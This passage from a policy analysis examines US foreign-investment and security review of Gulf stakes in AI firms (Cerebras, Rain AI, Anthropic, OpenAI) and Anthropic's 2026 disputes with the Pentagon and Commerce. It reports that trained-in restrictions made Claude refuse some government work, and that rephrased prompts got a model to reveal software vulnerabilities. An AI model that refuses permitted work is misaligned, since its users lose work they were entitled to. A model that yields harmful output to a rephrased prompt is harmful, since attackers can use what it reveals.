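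Suirui replied that it was willing to sell on reasonable terms and that a receiver would damage the business. The judge accepted that a receiver might cause disruption, but found that Suirui had already had "extensive opportunities to divest". On 26 May the court transferred control of Jupiter to a receiver while the case continued. The companies appealed within days.

The government had won control of Jupiter's management but had not yet forced a sale. More than two months later, Suirui was still resisting, and the dispute threatened to put Jupiter out of business, according to The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems, Part II*. An AI developer would probably be harder for a receiver to preserve than a hardware maker. Its researchers could leave for a competitor, and few investors would fund an expensive training run while a court case left the company's ownership in doubt.

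### The policy against open-ended agreements

The America First Investment Policy of February 2025 criticises "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" agreements. It favours concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time over permanent compliance duties. For example, a company might sell a sensitive division instead of promising to protect it indefinitely.

The policy's instruction to stop using such agreements covers investments from foreign adversary countries, as both Kirkland & Ellis and Dechert note. The policy lists China, Russia and Iran among these countries but none of the Gulf states, so a Gulf fund could still have to accept an agreement with no end date. Japan is not listed either, so the administration did not break this instruction when it obtained what the commerce secretary called a "perpetual" golden share in U.S. Steel four months after the policy was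 issued. The share is still hard to reconcile with the policy's general preference.

Dechert considers the fall in deals cleared with conditions consistent with the policy. But the fall began under President Biden, so Dechert does not see it as evidence that the policy was the cause. CFIUS ended 25 agreements in 2024 and 23 in 2025.

Companies with old agreements may benefit more. Section 721 already requires officials to review agreements periodically and to end or change any that a threat no longer justifies. Costello says the administration wants companies to come forward about what he calls "zombie" agreements, where the original risk has faded or other rules now cover it.

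A one-off remedy could work well for some risks at an AI developer. A Gulf fund can give up a board seat or exchange its shares for non-voting ones in a single step, and officials can easily confirm the change. But protecting model weights takes ongoing work, because the developer produces new ones every few months and someone has to check each time that the investor cannot access them.

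## What reviews of AI deals have required

In 2024 the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 tried a one-step remedy of this kind. It had agreed to buy voting shares in Cerebras, a Californian AI chipmaker. After notifying CFIUS, the companies switched to non-voting shares and argued that the committee no longer needed to review the deal, but CFIUS kept the case open for about six more months.

Cerebras is the best documented of four public cases that link Gulf investors with American AI companies. In another, the government made a Saudi fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a small chip designer. In a third, Anthropic itself excluded Saudi buyers from a sale of its shares. In the fourth, Microsoft invested in a Gulf company, G42, which had to give up its ties to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

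### Cerebras and G42

In its 2024 prospectus, Cerebras disclosed that a G42 fund had agreed to buy 22.9 million shares at $14.66 each, or about $335 million, if regulators approved. GovCon Wire, citing Reuters, put the resulting stake at more than 5 percent. If G42 placed a single order for more than $500 million of additional computers, it would also get an option to spend 10 percent of the order's value on more shares at a 17.5 percent discount. On a $1 billion order, G42 could have paid $100 million for shares worth about $121 million.

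G42 was already more important to Cerebras as a customer than as a shareholder. It provided more than 80 percent of the chipmaker's revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). It also owned the Condor Galaxy cloud service, through which Cerebras sold some of its computing power. Reuters reported that US officials worried Middle Eastern companies could give China access to advanced American AI technology, and G42 had worked closely with Huawei.

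| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | A G42 affiliate buys about 1 percent of Cerebras for $40 million |
| May 2024 | G42 agrees to buy another 22.9 million shares |
| September 2024 | Cerebras discloses its CFIUS notice; the companies, having switched to non-voting shares, ask to withdraw it |
| 31 March 2025 | Cerebras announces that it has settled matters with CFIUS |
| August 2025 | Cerebras and its investors rewrite the share purchase agreement |
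| 3 October 2025 | Cerebras withdraws its plan to list |
| December 2025 | Reuters reports that Cerebras's new filing no longer lists G42 as an investor |
| May 2026 | Cerebras lists at $185 a share |

CFIUS can review even a non-voting stake in a TID US business if the investor gains access to the company's technical information. Cerebras was very probably such a business, because it designs advanced chips. G42 ran Cerebras machines in its own cloud, and CFIUS may have wanted to know what G42 could learn from them and whether it would learn more by investing. This is a guess, since the committee does not publish its reasoning.

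The review continued after the terms changed. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reported in March that CFIUS was still considering the withdrawal request from September 2024. Cerebras put off its listing while it waited.

Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, but it was unclear what the committee had decided. EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* reported that the switch to non-voting shares had made clearance unnecessary, while Reuters reported that Cerebras had obtained clearance. CFIUS could have set conditions if it cleared the deal, but not if it found that it had no jurisdiction. No news report seems to have described any conditions.

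G42 appears never to have bought the shares. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) gives the size of the rewritten purchase agreement as 5.8 million shares, too few to include G42's 22.9 million, and investors had bought all 5.8 million by September 2024. At the end of March 2026 Cerebras had only about 2 million non-voting shares outstanding, so G42 cannot have bought its full allotment as non-voting shares.

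Reuters could not learn why G42 was no longer on the list of investors. Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg report in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* that Cerebras listed at $185 a share. At that price, G42's planned purchase would have been worth about $4.2 billion.

It is also doubtful that CFIUS caused the second delay to Cerebras's listing. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) links the October 2025 withdrawal to regulatory scrutiny. But Cerebras had settled with CFIUS six months earlier. It had also closed a $1.1 billion funding round only days before the withdrawal, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). Cerebras said its prospectus had become "stale" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That is plausible for a fast-growing business with a year-old filing, although the company would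 also have had reason to play down its regulatory troubles.

The review did little about G42's spending, which gave it more influence over Cerebras than its shares did. Semafor expected G42 to remain just as important to Cerebras after giving up its shares, and reported that Cerebras planned to deploy up to 40 megawatts of computing power in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI probably did more than the review to reduce Cerebras's dependence on G42, by agreeing to buy more than $20 billion of computing capacity and lending Cerebras $1 billion.

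DCSA would have looked at the same facts differently. If a company seeking a facility clearance gets 80 percent of its revenue from one foreign customer, that share is sixteen times the reporting threshold, and selling shares in the company does not change it. DCSA could have required Cerebras to find other customers before it granted a clearance, but nothing public suggests that Cerebras was in talks with DCSA about one.

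Some Abu Dhabi money also stayed in Cerebras as voting shares. Funds connected with Alpha Wave, a New York investment manager, held 6.5 percent of the votes before the listing. A joint venture between Alpha Wave and Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, runs the largest of these funds. That fund bought 3.1 million shares in September 2024, in the funding round that G42 was waiting to join. Whether CFIUS would treat the fund as a foreign person depends on how much control Lunate has over the joint venture.

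### Rain AI and Prosperity7

Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund backed by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI after a CFIUS review. Rain was a Californian start-up designing chips modelled on the brain. Prosperity7 had led Rain's $25 million funding round in 2022, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was an earlier investor. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley firm, bought the shares.

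Only the President can order such a sale, and no presidential order against Prosperity7 is on record. The fund must therefore have yielded during the review, perhaps by accepting a sale as a condition. The price and terms are not public. It is also not known whether Prosperity7 had a seat on Rain's board, or whether the parties told CFIUS about the investment before making it.

Rain and Cerebras were in similar businesses, and both had minority investors with ties to a Gulf state. Prosperity7 had to give up its stake in Rain, but CFIUS apparently let G42 keep its stake in Cerebras. Several differences could explain this. Prosperity7 had led its funding round, and lead investors often get a board seat or detailed information about the company. G42 had given up its voting rights and promised to cut its ties with Huawei. The decisions also came under different presidents. Too little has been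 published about either case for outsiders to tell which difference mattered.

Forcing an investor to sell its stake can hurt a start-up more than the investor. WIRED reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were ready, and that losing the Saudi fund could make it harder for Rain to bring them to market. If CFIUS forces out a start-up's only lead backer, the company may be unable to afford to finish its product, whereas a large developer could replace an investor much more easily.

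### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, it owned nearly 8 percent of Anthropic. In March 2024 the managers of the bankruptcy agreed to sell about two thirds of those shares for $884 million. The largest buyer, at nearly $500 million, was ATIC Third International Investment, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala.

Anthropic imposed the ban on Saudi buyers. CNBC reported at the time that the company had told the bankers handling the sale it would not accept Saudi money, citing national security. Anthropic's founders had a right to challenge proposed buyers. CNBC did not attribute the ban to CFIUS or the bankruptcy court.

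Anthropic objected to Saudi Arabia but accepted Abu Dhabi, while CFIUS would have ranked the risks of the two the other way around. Four months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Mideast Wealth Funds Draw Greater US Scrutiny Over China Ties* (2023) had reported that American officials were especially concerned about Abu Dhabi because the same few members of the royal family made its decisions on national security, foreign policy and investment. Anthropic may have been considering human rights or its reputation as well as technology transfer.

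According to CNBC, the Anthropic shares that Mubadala bought from FTX had no voting rights. If they also came with no right to technical information, the purchase would have been outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. Neither Mubadala nor Anthropic seems to have said whether anyone filed with CFIUS.

A company can drop a ban like Anthropic's whenever it wants. Anthropic took money from Qatar the following year and from Abu Dhabi's MGX in 2026. UAE Perspectives (2026), a site that promotes Emirati investment, presents MGX's stake as building on Mubadala's 2024 stake. If the ban had been part of a national security agreement, Anthropic would have needed the government's consent to drop it.

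### Microsoft's investment in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American businesses, so it had no jurisdiction over an American investment in Abu Dhabi. Separate American rules on investment abroad took effect in January 2025, but they would not have covered the deal either. They target technology in "countries of concern", above all China (Schwartz 2025, *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence*).

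According to AGBI, G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States before the investment could go ahead. EnterpriseAM reports that G42 also agreed to sell its Chinese investments. The US government had leverage because G42 wanted advanced American chips, which it could not import without export licences.

Microsoft described its arrangement with G42 as a binding agreement, developed with both governments, that set standards for the safe and responsible use of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

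The full agreement is not public, and Microsoft is partly responsible for enforcing it. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London. But Microsoft wants the partnership to succeed, so it has a reason to overlook small breaches. Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had not properly briefed Congress on the deal.

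This approach reached further than a typical CFIUS condition. A condition on G42's Cerebras shares might have protected Cerebras's designs, but the Microsoft deal changed the equipment G42 used in its own business and the companies it invested in. The government still had this leverage in November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. HUMAIN became a shareholder in xAI a few months later. The department can therefore put pressure on an investor in a leading developer even if CFIUS cannot review the investment.

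### The dispute over ties to China

Bloomberg Law reported in 2023 that more than half a dozen acquisitions were under review, including deals by Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's PIF. US officials feared that critical technology, infrastructure and data could pass through the United Arab Emirates to Beijing. Gulf funds' acquisitions and investments in China had risen from about $100 million in 2022 to $2.3 billion in 2023. G42 had hired a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com for its $10 billion technology fund and built up a team in China.

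The officials spoke anonymously and described what might happen, so their account is weak evidence that any fund had passed on technology. In 2023 Gulf funds took part in American deals worth more than $23 billion, roughly ten times as much as they put into China, but a fund could pass on a chip design through one close partnership, without a large Chinese portfolio.

Gulf governments replied that they could be trusted with both relationships. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said his country was working positively with CFIUS and protecting sensitive technology. Other Gulf officials said they were not trying to replace the United States as their main investment partner.

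CFIUS and the funds clashed most directly over how to prove the funds' independence from China. CFIUS asked to see several funds' internal accounts, and the funds resisted giving a foreign government their full records. CFIUS cannot check a fund's independence if it sees only what the fund chooses to show, but a state fund's accounts can reveal its government's finances and diplomatic plans. The Known Investor Program may revive this dispute, since it depends on funds giving the Treasury information in advance.

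Some funds made concessions on their Chinese holdings. Schwartz notes that G42 sold its stake in TikTok's owner ByteDance, and that Saudi Arabia has offered to give up Chinese AI investments if the United States requires it. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, said he was "glad to see" G42 reduce its exposure, according to NBC Miami. Such sales do not undo past cooperation, and they achieve little if the buyer is another company under the same ruler.

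Prosperity7's behaviour gives reason to doubt the Saudi offer. In May 2024, six months after the report of its forced exit from Rain, it became the only foreign investor in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of language models. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025. Evidently, the fund either did not see the Rain case as a reason to stay out of Chinese AI or decided that it had less to lose after being forced out of an American company.

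Schwartz nevertheless predicts that Saudi Arabia will choose American AI over Chinese AI if it has to. She may be right, given how much the kingdom wants American chips. Her suggestion that CFIUS could reach Saudi investments in China is less convincing. The committee can count a stake in Zhipu against a Saudi investor when it reviews an American deal, but it has no power over the stake itself.

In an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA, Elly Rostoum warns that money entering American technology companies can keep "parallel ties to China" through subsidiaries and investment funds that hide the real owners. She also points out that a company may take foreign money and still be legally barred from sharing controlled technology with the investor. That restriction is limited for an AI developer, because much of what the developer knows about training a model may not be on any export-control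 list.

### Gulf stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that CFIUS or DCSA has acted on any of the 2025 and 2026 Gulf investments in the three developers. The companies do not appear to have announced a review, and major news organisations do not appear to have reported one. The clearest government action against one of the developers concerned military use of its models rather than foreign investment. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not remove certain limits on that use, according to Rostoum.

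This silence is weak evidence because CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential. The public learned about Cerebras from a stock-market prospectus and about Rain from a leak. The FTX sale went through a bankruptcy court, and Microsoft announced its own deal. An investment with no prospectus, leak, court case or company announcement could go through a full review without outsiders hearing of it.

The silence fits several possibilities:

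- **The investments are outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.** This is likely for any fund that holds a small passive stake.
- **The parties filed and CFIUS cleared them without conditions.** A short declaration would leave no public trace.
- **CFIUS set conditions that remain confidential.** It might have barred a fund from receiving technical information, for example. The fund and the developer would have little reason to publicise this.
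- **Nobody filed a reviewable deal.** CFIUS could still open a case, as it did with Jupiter Systems four years after the purchase.

The stock-market listings make a serious unresolved dispute less likely. Cerebras had to tell investors about its CFIUS notice and then postponed its listing. SpaceX and Anthropic listed in 2026 without any reported delay over their Gulf shareholders. The comparison has limits because G42 supplied most of Cerebras's revenue, whereas Anthropic could lose MGX as a shareholder without much effect on its business. Anthropic's lawyers might therefore not consider a review important enough to disclose.

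MGX co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Co-leading a round does not by itself give an investor a board seat or access to technology, and there is no report that MGX received either. But lead investors usually help negotiate a round's terms, so CFIUS would have good reason to read the side agreements rather than assume the investment is passive. MGX's dealings with the President's family business give outsiders another reason to want to know whether CFIUS read them.

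Official statistics won't settle the matter soon. HUMAIN's investment in xAI and both of MGX's known investments in Anthropic took place in 2026, and CFIUS published its 2025 figures only in August. Its report on 2026 will probably appear in mid-2027, and it will count filings by country and industry without naming the companies.

OpenAI's position most resembles that of Cerebras. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, and G42, which helped found MGX and has the same chairman, is building the Stargate UAE data centre with OpenAI. CFIUS cannot normally review the data centre contract. But if G42's engineers learned non-public details of OpenAI's technology through that work, the committee could ask whether MGX's investment had helped them get access. The regulations are unclear on how to treat information that reaches an investor's sister company under a separate contract, and the committee has not explained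 how it handled the similar overlap at Cerebras.

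## How far these tools reach into a developer's conduct

FOCI agreements and CFIUS conditions give the government detailed control over a foreign investor's role in an AI developer, but much less over the developer's own decisions. In 2026 the Trump administration clashed twice with Anthropic, first over military uses of its models and then over foreign nationals' access to them. Both times officials used laws that apply whether or not a company has foreign shareholders.

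### What officials can change

| Part of the business | FOCI agreement | CFIUS conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Outside directors, or proxy holders who vote the owner's shares | Security directors, or no seat for the investor |
| The investor's rights | Limits on them, or their removal | A cap on the stake, non-voting shares or a sale |
| Access to weights and data | Keeps the owner out, and keeps non-citizens out of classified work | Keeps the investor out; can limit where data sits and who handles it |
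| Safety policy | Only indirectly, through the directors | Only where it affects a risk from the foreign deal |
| Prices | Almost nothing outside dealings with the owner's group | Almost nothing |
| Refusal of military uses | Only if a foreign interest is behind the refusal | At most, a promise to keep supplying the government |
| A developer with no foreign interest | Nothing | Nothing |

The government would come closest to controlling a developer's safety policy if a foreign owner held most of the shares and DCSA required a proxy agreement. The proxy holders would then vote on whether to release a model. They would have to put the national interest first, but DCSA could not tell them how to vote. None of the three leading developers is near this position. If a Gulf fund won a seat on Anthropic's board of seven, a security control agreement might add a single outside director.

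CFIUS has even less power over prices. It might limit what a foreign-owned company could charge the armed forces if officials feared that the owner would exploit the military's dependence on the company. But it could not order a developer to make its chatbot cheaper for the public, because that price has nothing to do with the investor.

Under the foreign ownership rules, DCSA's response to a developer that refuses military work depends on why it refused. Suppose a Gulf fund told Calder AI, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, that it would stop investing unless Calder kept its models out of an operation near the fund's home country. DCSA could treat the fund's demand as foreign influence that might harm a classified contract. If Calder's American founders turned down the same work on principle, DCSA would have no foreign influence to remove.

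### The dispute over military uses

Anthropic had already passed FOCI review. DCSA gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). DCSA must therefore have found either that Anthropic was not under FOCI or that protective measures were enough to address it. It is unclear whether the vetting covered Qatar's September 2025 investment.

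Anthropic's terms for military users already banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare when DCSA granted the clearance. The bans were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used its models and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

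On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its models without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Section 721, the CFIUS law, is part of the same act, but the power Hegseth threatened to use does not depend on foreign investment.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March.

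The government ended up defending its actions under two different laws, and the results so far are mixed:

| Action | Legal basis | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from national security systems | Section 3252 of title 10, a defence procurement law | A district court ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
| Exclusion from the department's supply chain, including as a subcontractor | Section 4713 of title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
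| Ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | The district court ruled it unlawful |

### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the explanation is that neither Section 3252 nor Section 4713 defines risk by who owns the supplier. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 refers to "any person", and also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

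The district court held that section 3252 targets covert acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with its models after delivery, but backed away from that argument because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The department still claimed that it could no longer trust the company, largely because of the company's public criticism. The court found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic due process.

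The court also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges reached the opposite conclusion under section 4713. They reasoned that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. The judges rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than on its opinions.

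The evidence about past failures is less damaging to Anthropic than it first appears. In one incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation. Still, the appeals court's argument does not depend on secret access to the model. A model with trained-in restrictions could refuse an unusual request during an operation even if nobody at Anthropic intended it to, and prior testing might not reveal this.

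CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but the concern is reasonable because many software suppliers restrict how customers use their products.

Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), a legal commentator predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction,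 but they show that the panel's decision may not be final.

Anthropic has lost business because of the exclusion but has kept both bans in its terms. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

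Foreign ownership law would have been a poor fit for this dispute. The department's four-page memo cited Anthropic's contract terms, its conduct in the negotiations, its statements to the press and its questions about the overseas operation, none of which concerned a foreign investor. DCSA could have reopened Anthropic's clearance if it had evidence that a Gulf fund was behind the two bans, but no such evidence is public, and Anthropic's founders and its trust control the board. CFIUS would have needed to identify a risk that came from a particular foreign investment.

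Section 4713 was also more useful to the department. Withdrawing a facility clearance would have ended Anthropic's access to classified information, but contractors could still have used Claude in unclassified military work.

### The Commerce Department's June order

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, even an employee in the United States, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut the models down worldwide.

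Amazon researchers reportedly found that they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and the company took this finding to the White House. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and also sells competing models. If the reports are right, an American shareholder did more to interrupt Anthropic's business than any Gulf fund is known to have done. FOCI and CFIUS reviews do not cover influence from American shareholders.

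The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models could produce the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal for a model that writes secure code. Some also pointed out that defenders use these models to find flaws in their own software.

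Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

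Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented in two respects. Commerce had previously tried to control the weights of AI models but not the models themselves. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks it now. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but this is a less persuasive reason to shut out a Canadian office worker.

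On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but because the restrictions ended so quickly, the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

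The order also seems to have influenced other developers. On 26 June another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It did so at the government's request, without a formal order.

CFIUS has no general power over a developer's foreign customers, because a chatbot subscription is not an investment. The FOCI rules' limits on non-citizens don't apply to members of the public who use a commercial product.

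However, the order may have briefly widened CFIUS's powers. The committee's definition of critical technology includes emerging technologies that Commerce controls under the same section of the 2018 act. If the letter counted as such a control, Anthropic's newest models were critical technologies for 18 days. A foreign fund that bought shares with a board observer's seat during that time might have had to notify CFIUS.

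### Whether state investors need firmer limits

Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, argues that the United States should scrutinize foreign investment in companies that provide military AI much more closely. The armed forces already use leading models for intelligence analysis, logistics and targeting in the Iran war, so who governs these companies has become a defence question. She counts $10.5 trillion in investment pledges to the United States since 2025, about half from foreign government investors. The United Arab Emirates has pledged $1.4 trillion and Qatar $1.2 trillion.

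The argument for acting now is that influence is easier to prevent than to remove, especially the soft power that Amodei described. The government could insist that foreign investors hold only non-voting shares and have no board observers, and require developers to name the people behind every investment vehicle. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies makes a related argument in asking the Pentagon to extend its ownership checks to commercial contracts.

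Rostoum's figures show the scale of Gulf ambitions better than they show the risk at any AI developer. The pledges also cover factories, energy and cloud computing, and she accepts that some of the money may never arrive. The Gulf funds' known stakes in the leading developers appear small, and the founders or a non-profit control the votes. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which Rostoum presents as an example of the problem, the company's American managers refused the Pentagon's terms. Tighter limits on foreign shareholders would not have changed their answer.

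The Trump administration's investment policy encourages passive investment. Amodei's memo to staff made the business case for taking Gulf money on those terms. The national security argument is that American developers need enormous amounts of capital to stay ahead of Chinese ones. If a fund has no votes, no board seat and no technical information, a long review delays the money without protecting anything. Officials could spend that time on investors who want access.

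Rostoum replies that the United States accepts this money by choice, not necessity. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing supports her view for now. But the company has committed to spend far more on computing power than it raised, and public investors may be less willing to invest in a downturn.

The word "allied" also covers very different countries, and no Gulf state is among the close allies whose investors CFIUS partly exempts from review. The two sides could probably agree that a small and truly passive stake is harmless. They disagree about how much the government should do to check that it stays passive, and about whether the hope of future money is a form of control.

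### Discretion, secrecy and the President's family business

Other critics worry more about the government than about the investors. According to Small Wars Journal, law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to officials applying export controls to one disfavoured company without published criteria. The Cato Institute warns that developers will have to keep watching for the next "creative" use of the law.

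The timing of the June order gave reason for suspicion. It came a little over three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and two days later Hegseth boasted online that his department had removed the company "forever". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models. It suggests that officials could end the speculation by publicly describing the threat they were addressing and the steps a developer must take.

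SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a different relationship with the administration. Even so, it warned investors that its government business could suffer if that relationship soured, according to Washington Technology.

These examples come from procurement and export control law, but the argument applies at least as strongly to CFIUS. The committee has wide discretion over conditions and keeps its cases secret, so an administration could clear a friend's investment and burden a critic's, and outsiders could not compare the two cases.

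MGX's dealings with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, have made this concern more specific. In May 2025 Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX would use the company's dollar-pegged coin to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty can earn interest on the reserves behind its coins. At 4 percent, $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation.

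Two weeks later the White House agreed to let the United Arab Emirates buy hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, many of them for G42. The New York Times examined the two deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that one was an explicit exchange for the other. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct connection. Four days before Trump's inauguration, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million.

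Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, saying that his children manage his assets in a trust. World Liberty denied that the deal had anything to do with chip policy. Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, called for investigations.

None of this reporting shows that CFIUS treated MGX leniently, or even that it reviewed MGX's investments in AI developers. If it did review them, career officials may have done so carefully and found nothing wrong. But the public has no way to check, and the President would have made the final decision if the committee had sent him one of these cases.

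The government's defenders can answer that secrecy protects intelligence sources and companies' trade secrets, and that publishing the criteria would show a hostile investor how to avoid review. The D.C. Circuit decision also supports giving officials wide discretion over national security. Both arguments justify keeping evidence secret, but they are weaker reasons for hiding the outcome of a case.

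### Courts, appeals and Congress

The main legal protection for companies in a CFIUS case comes from Ralls v. CFIUS, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls was an American company with two Chinese owners. In 2012 it bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near restricted Navy airspace, and notified CFIUS only after the purchase. President Obama ordered it to sell them.

The court held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Before such an order, a company must receive notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The government argued that section 721 barred the case because courts may not review the President's decision. The judges replied that Congress had not clearly barred constitutional challenges to the procedure. They did not consider whether the wind farms were dangerous. The two sides settled in 2015.

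A Gulf fund would get limited help from the Ralls decision. It might learn that officials were worried about its partners in China without seeing the underlying intelligence. It could correct factual mistakes in the unclassified evidence, but it could not ask a judge to reassess the risk. A foreign fund with no property or presence in the United States might not have these rights at all. In the Jupiter Systems case, the judge rejected the Chinese parent's due process objections.

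The California court used almost the same standard for Anthropic's designation under section 3252. It found no urgent reason for the government to act before giving Anthropic notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had met its duties under section 4713, which lets officials delay notice in urgent cases.

A company challenging the committee rather than the President must go to the D.C. Circuit. Developers have even less protection under the FOCI rules, where the only administrative appeal is to DCSA's own director. A developer could then sue, but judges rarely second-guess security clearance decisions. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court said nobody has a right to a clearance.

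Congress receives more information than the public. CFIUS must report the results of completed cases to congressional leaders and the relevant committees, and brief them on request. These reports can expose a pattern of favouritism only if members read them closely and are willing to confront the administration. Confidentiality rules also limit what members can say publicly.

The Anthropic dispute shows how an administration can turn such reports into a formality. Under section 3252, the Defense Secretary had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed any alternative. This omission had no effect until a lawsuit, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as one of the reasons the designation was unlawful.

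### Government directors and golden shares

The narrowest remedy would be clearer rules for the powers officials already have. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a technical threshold for the models it is concerned about, so that every developer knows when it needs a licence. This would address the complaint that officials singled out Anthropic, though a fixed threshold could quickly become outdated.

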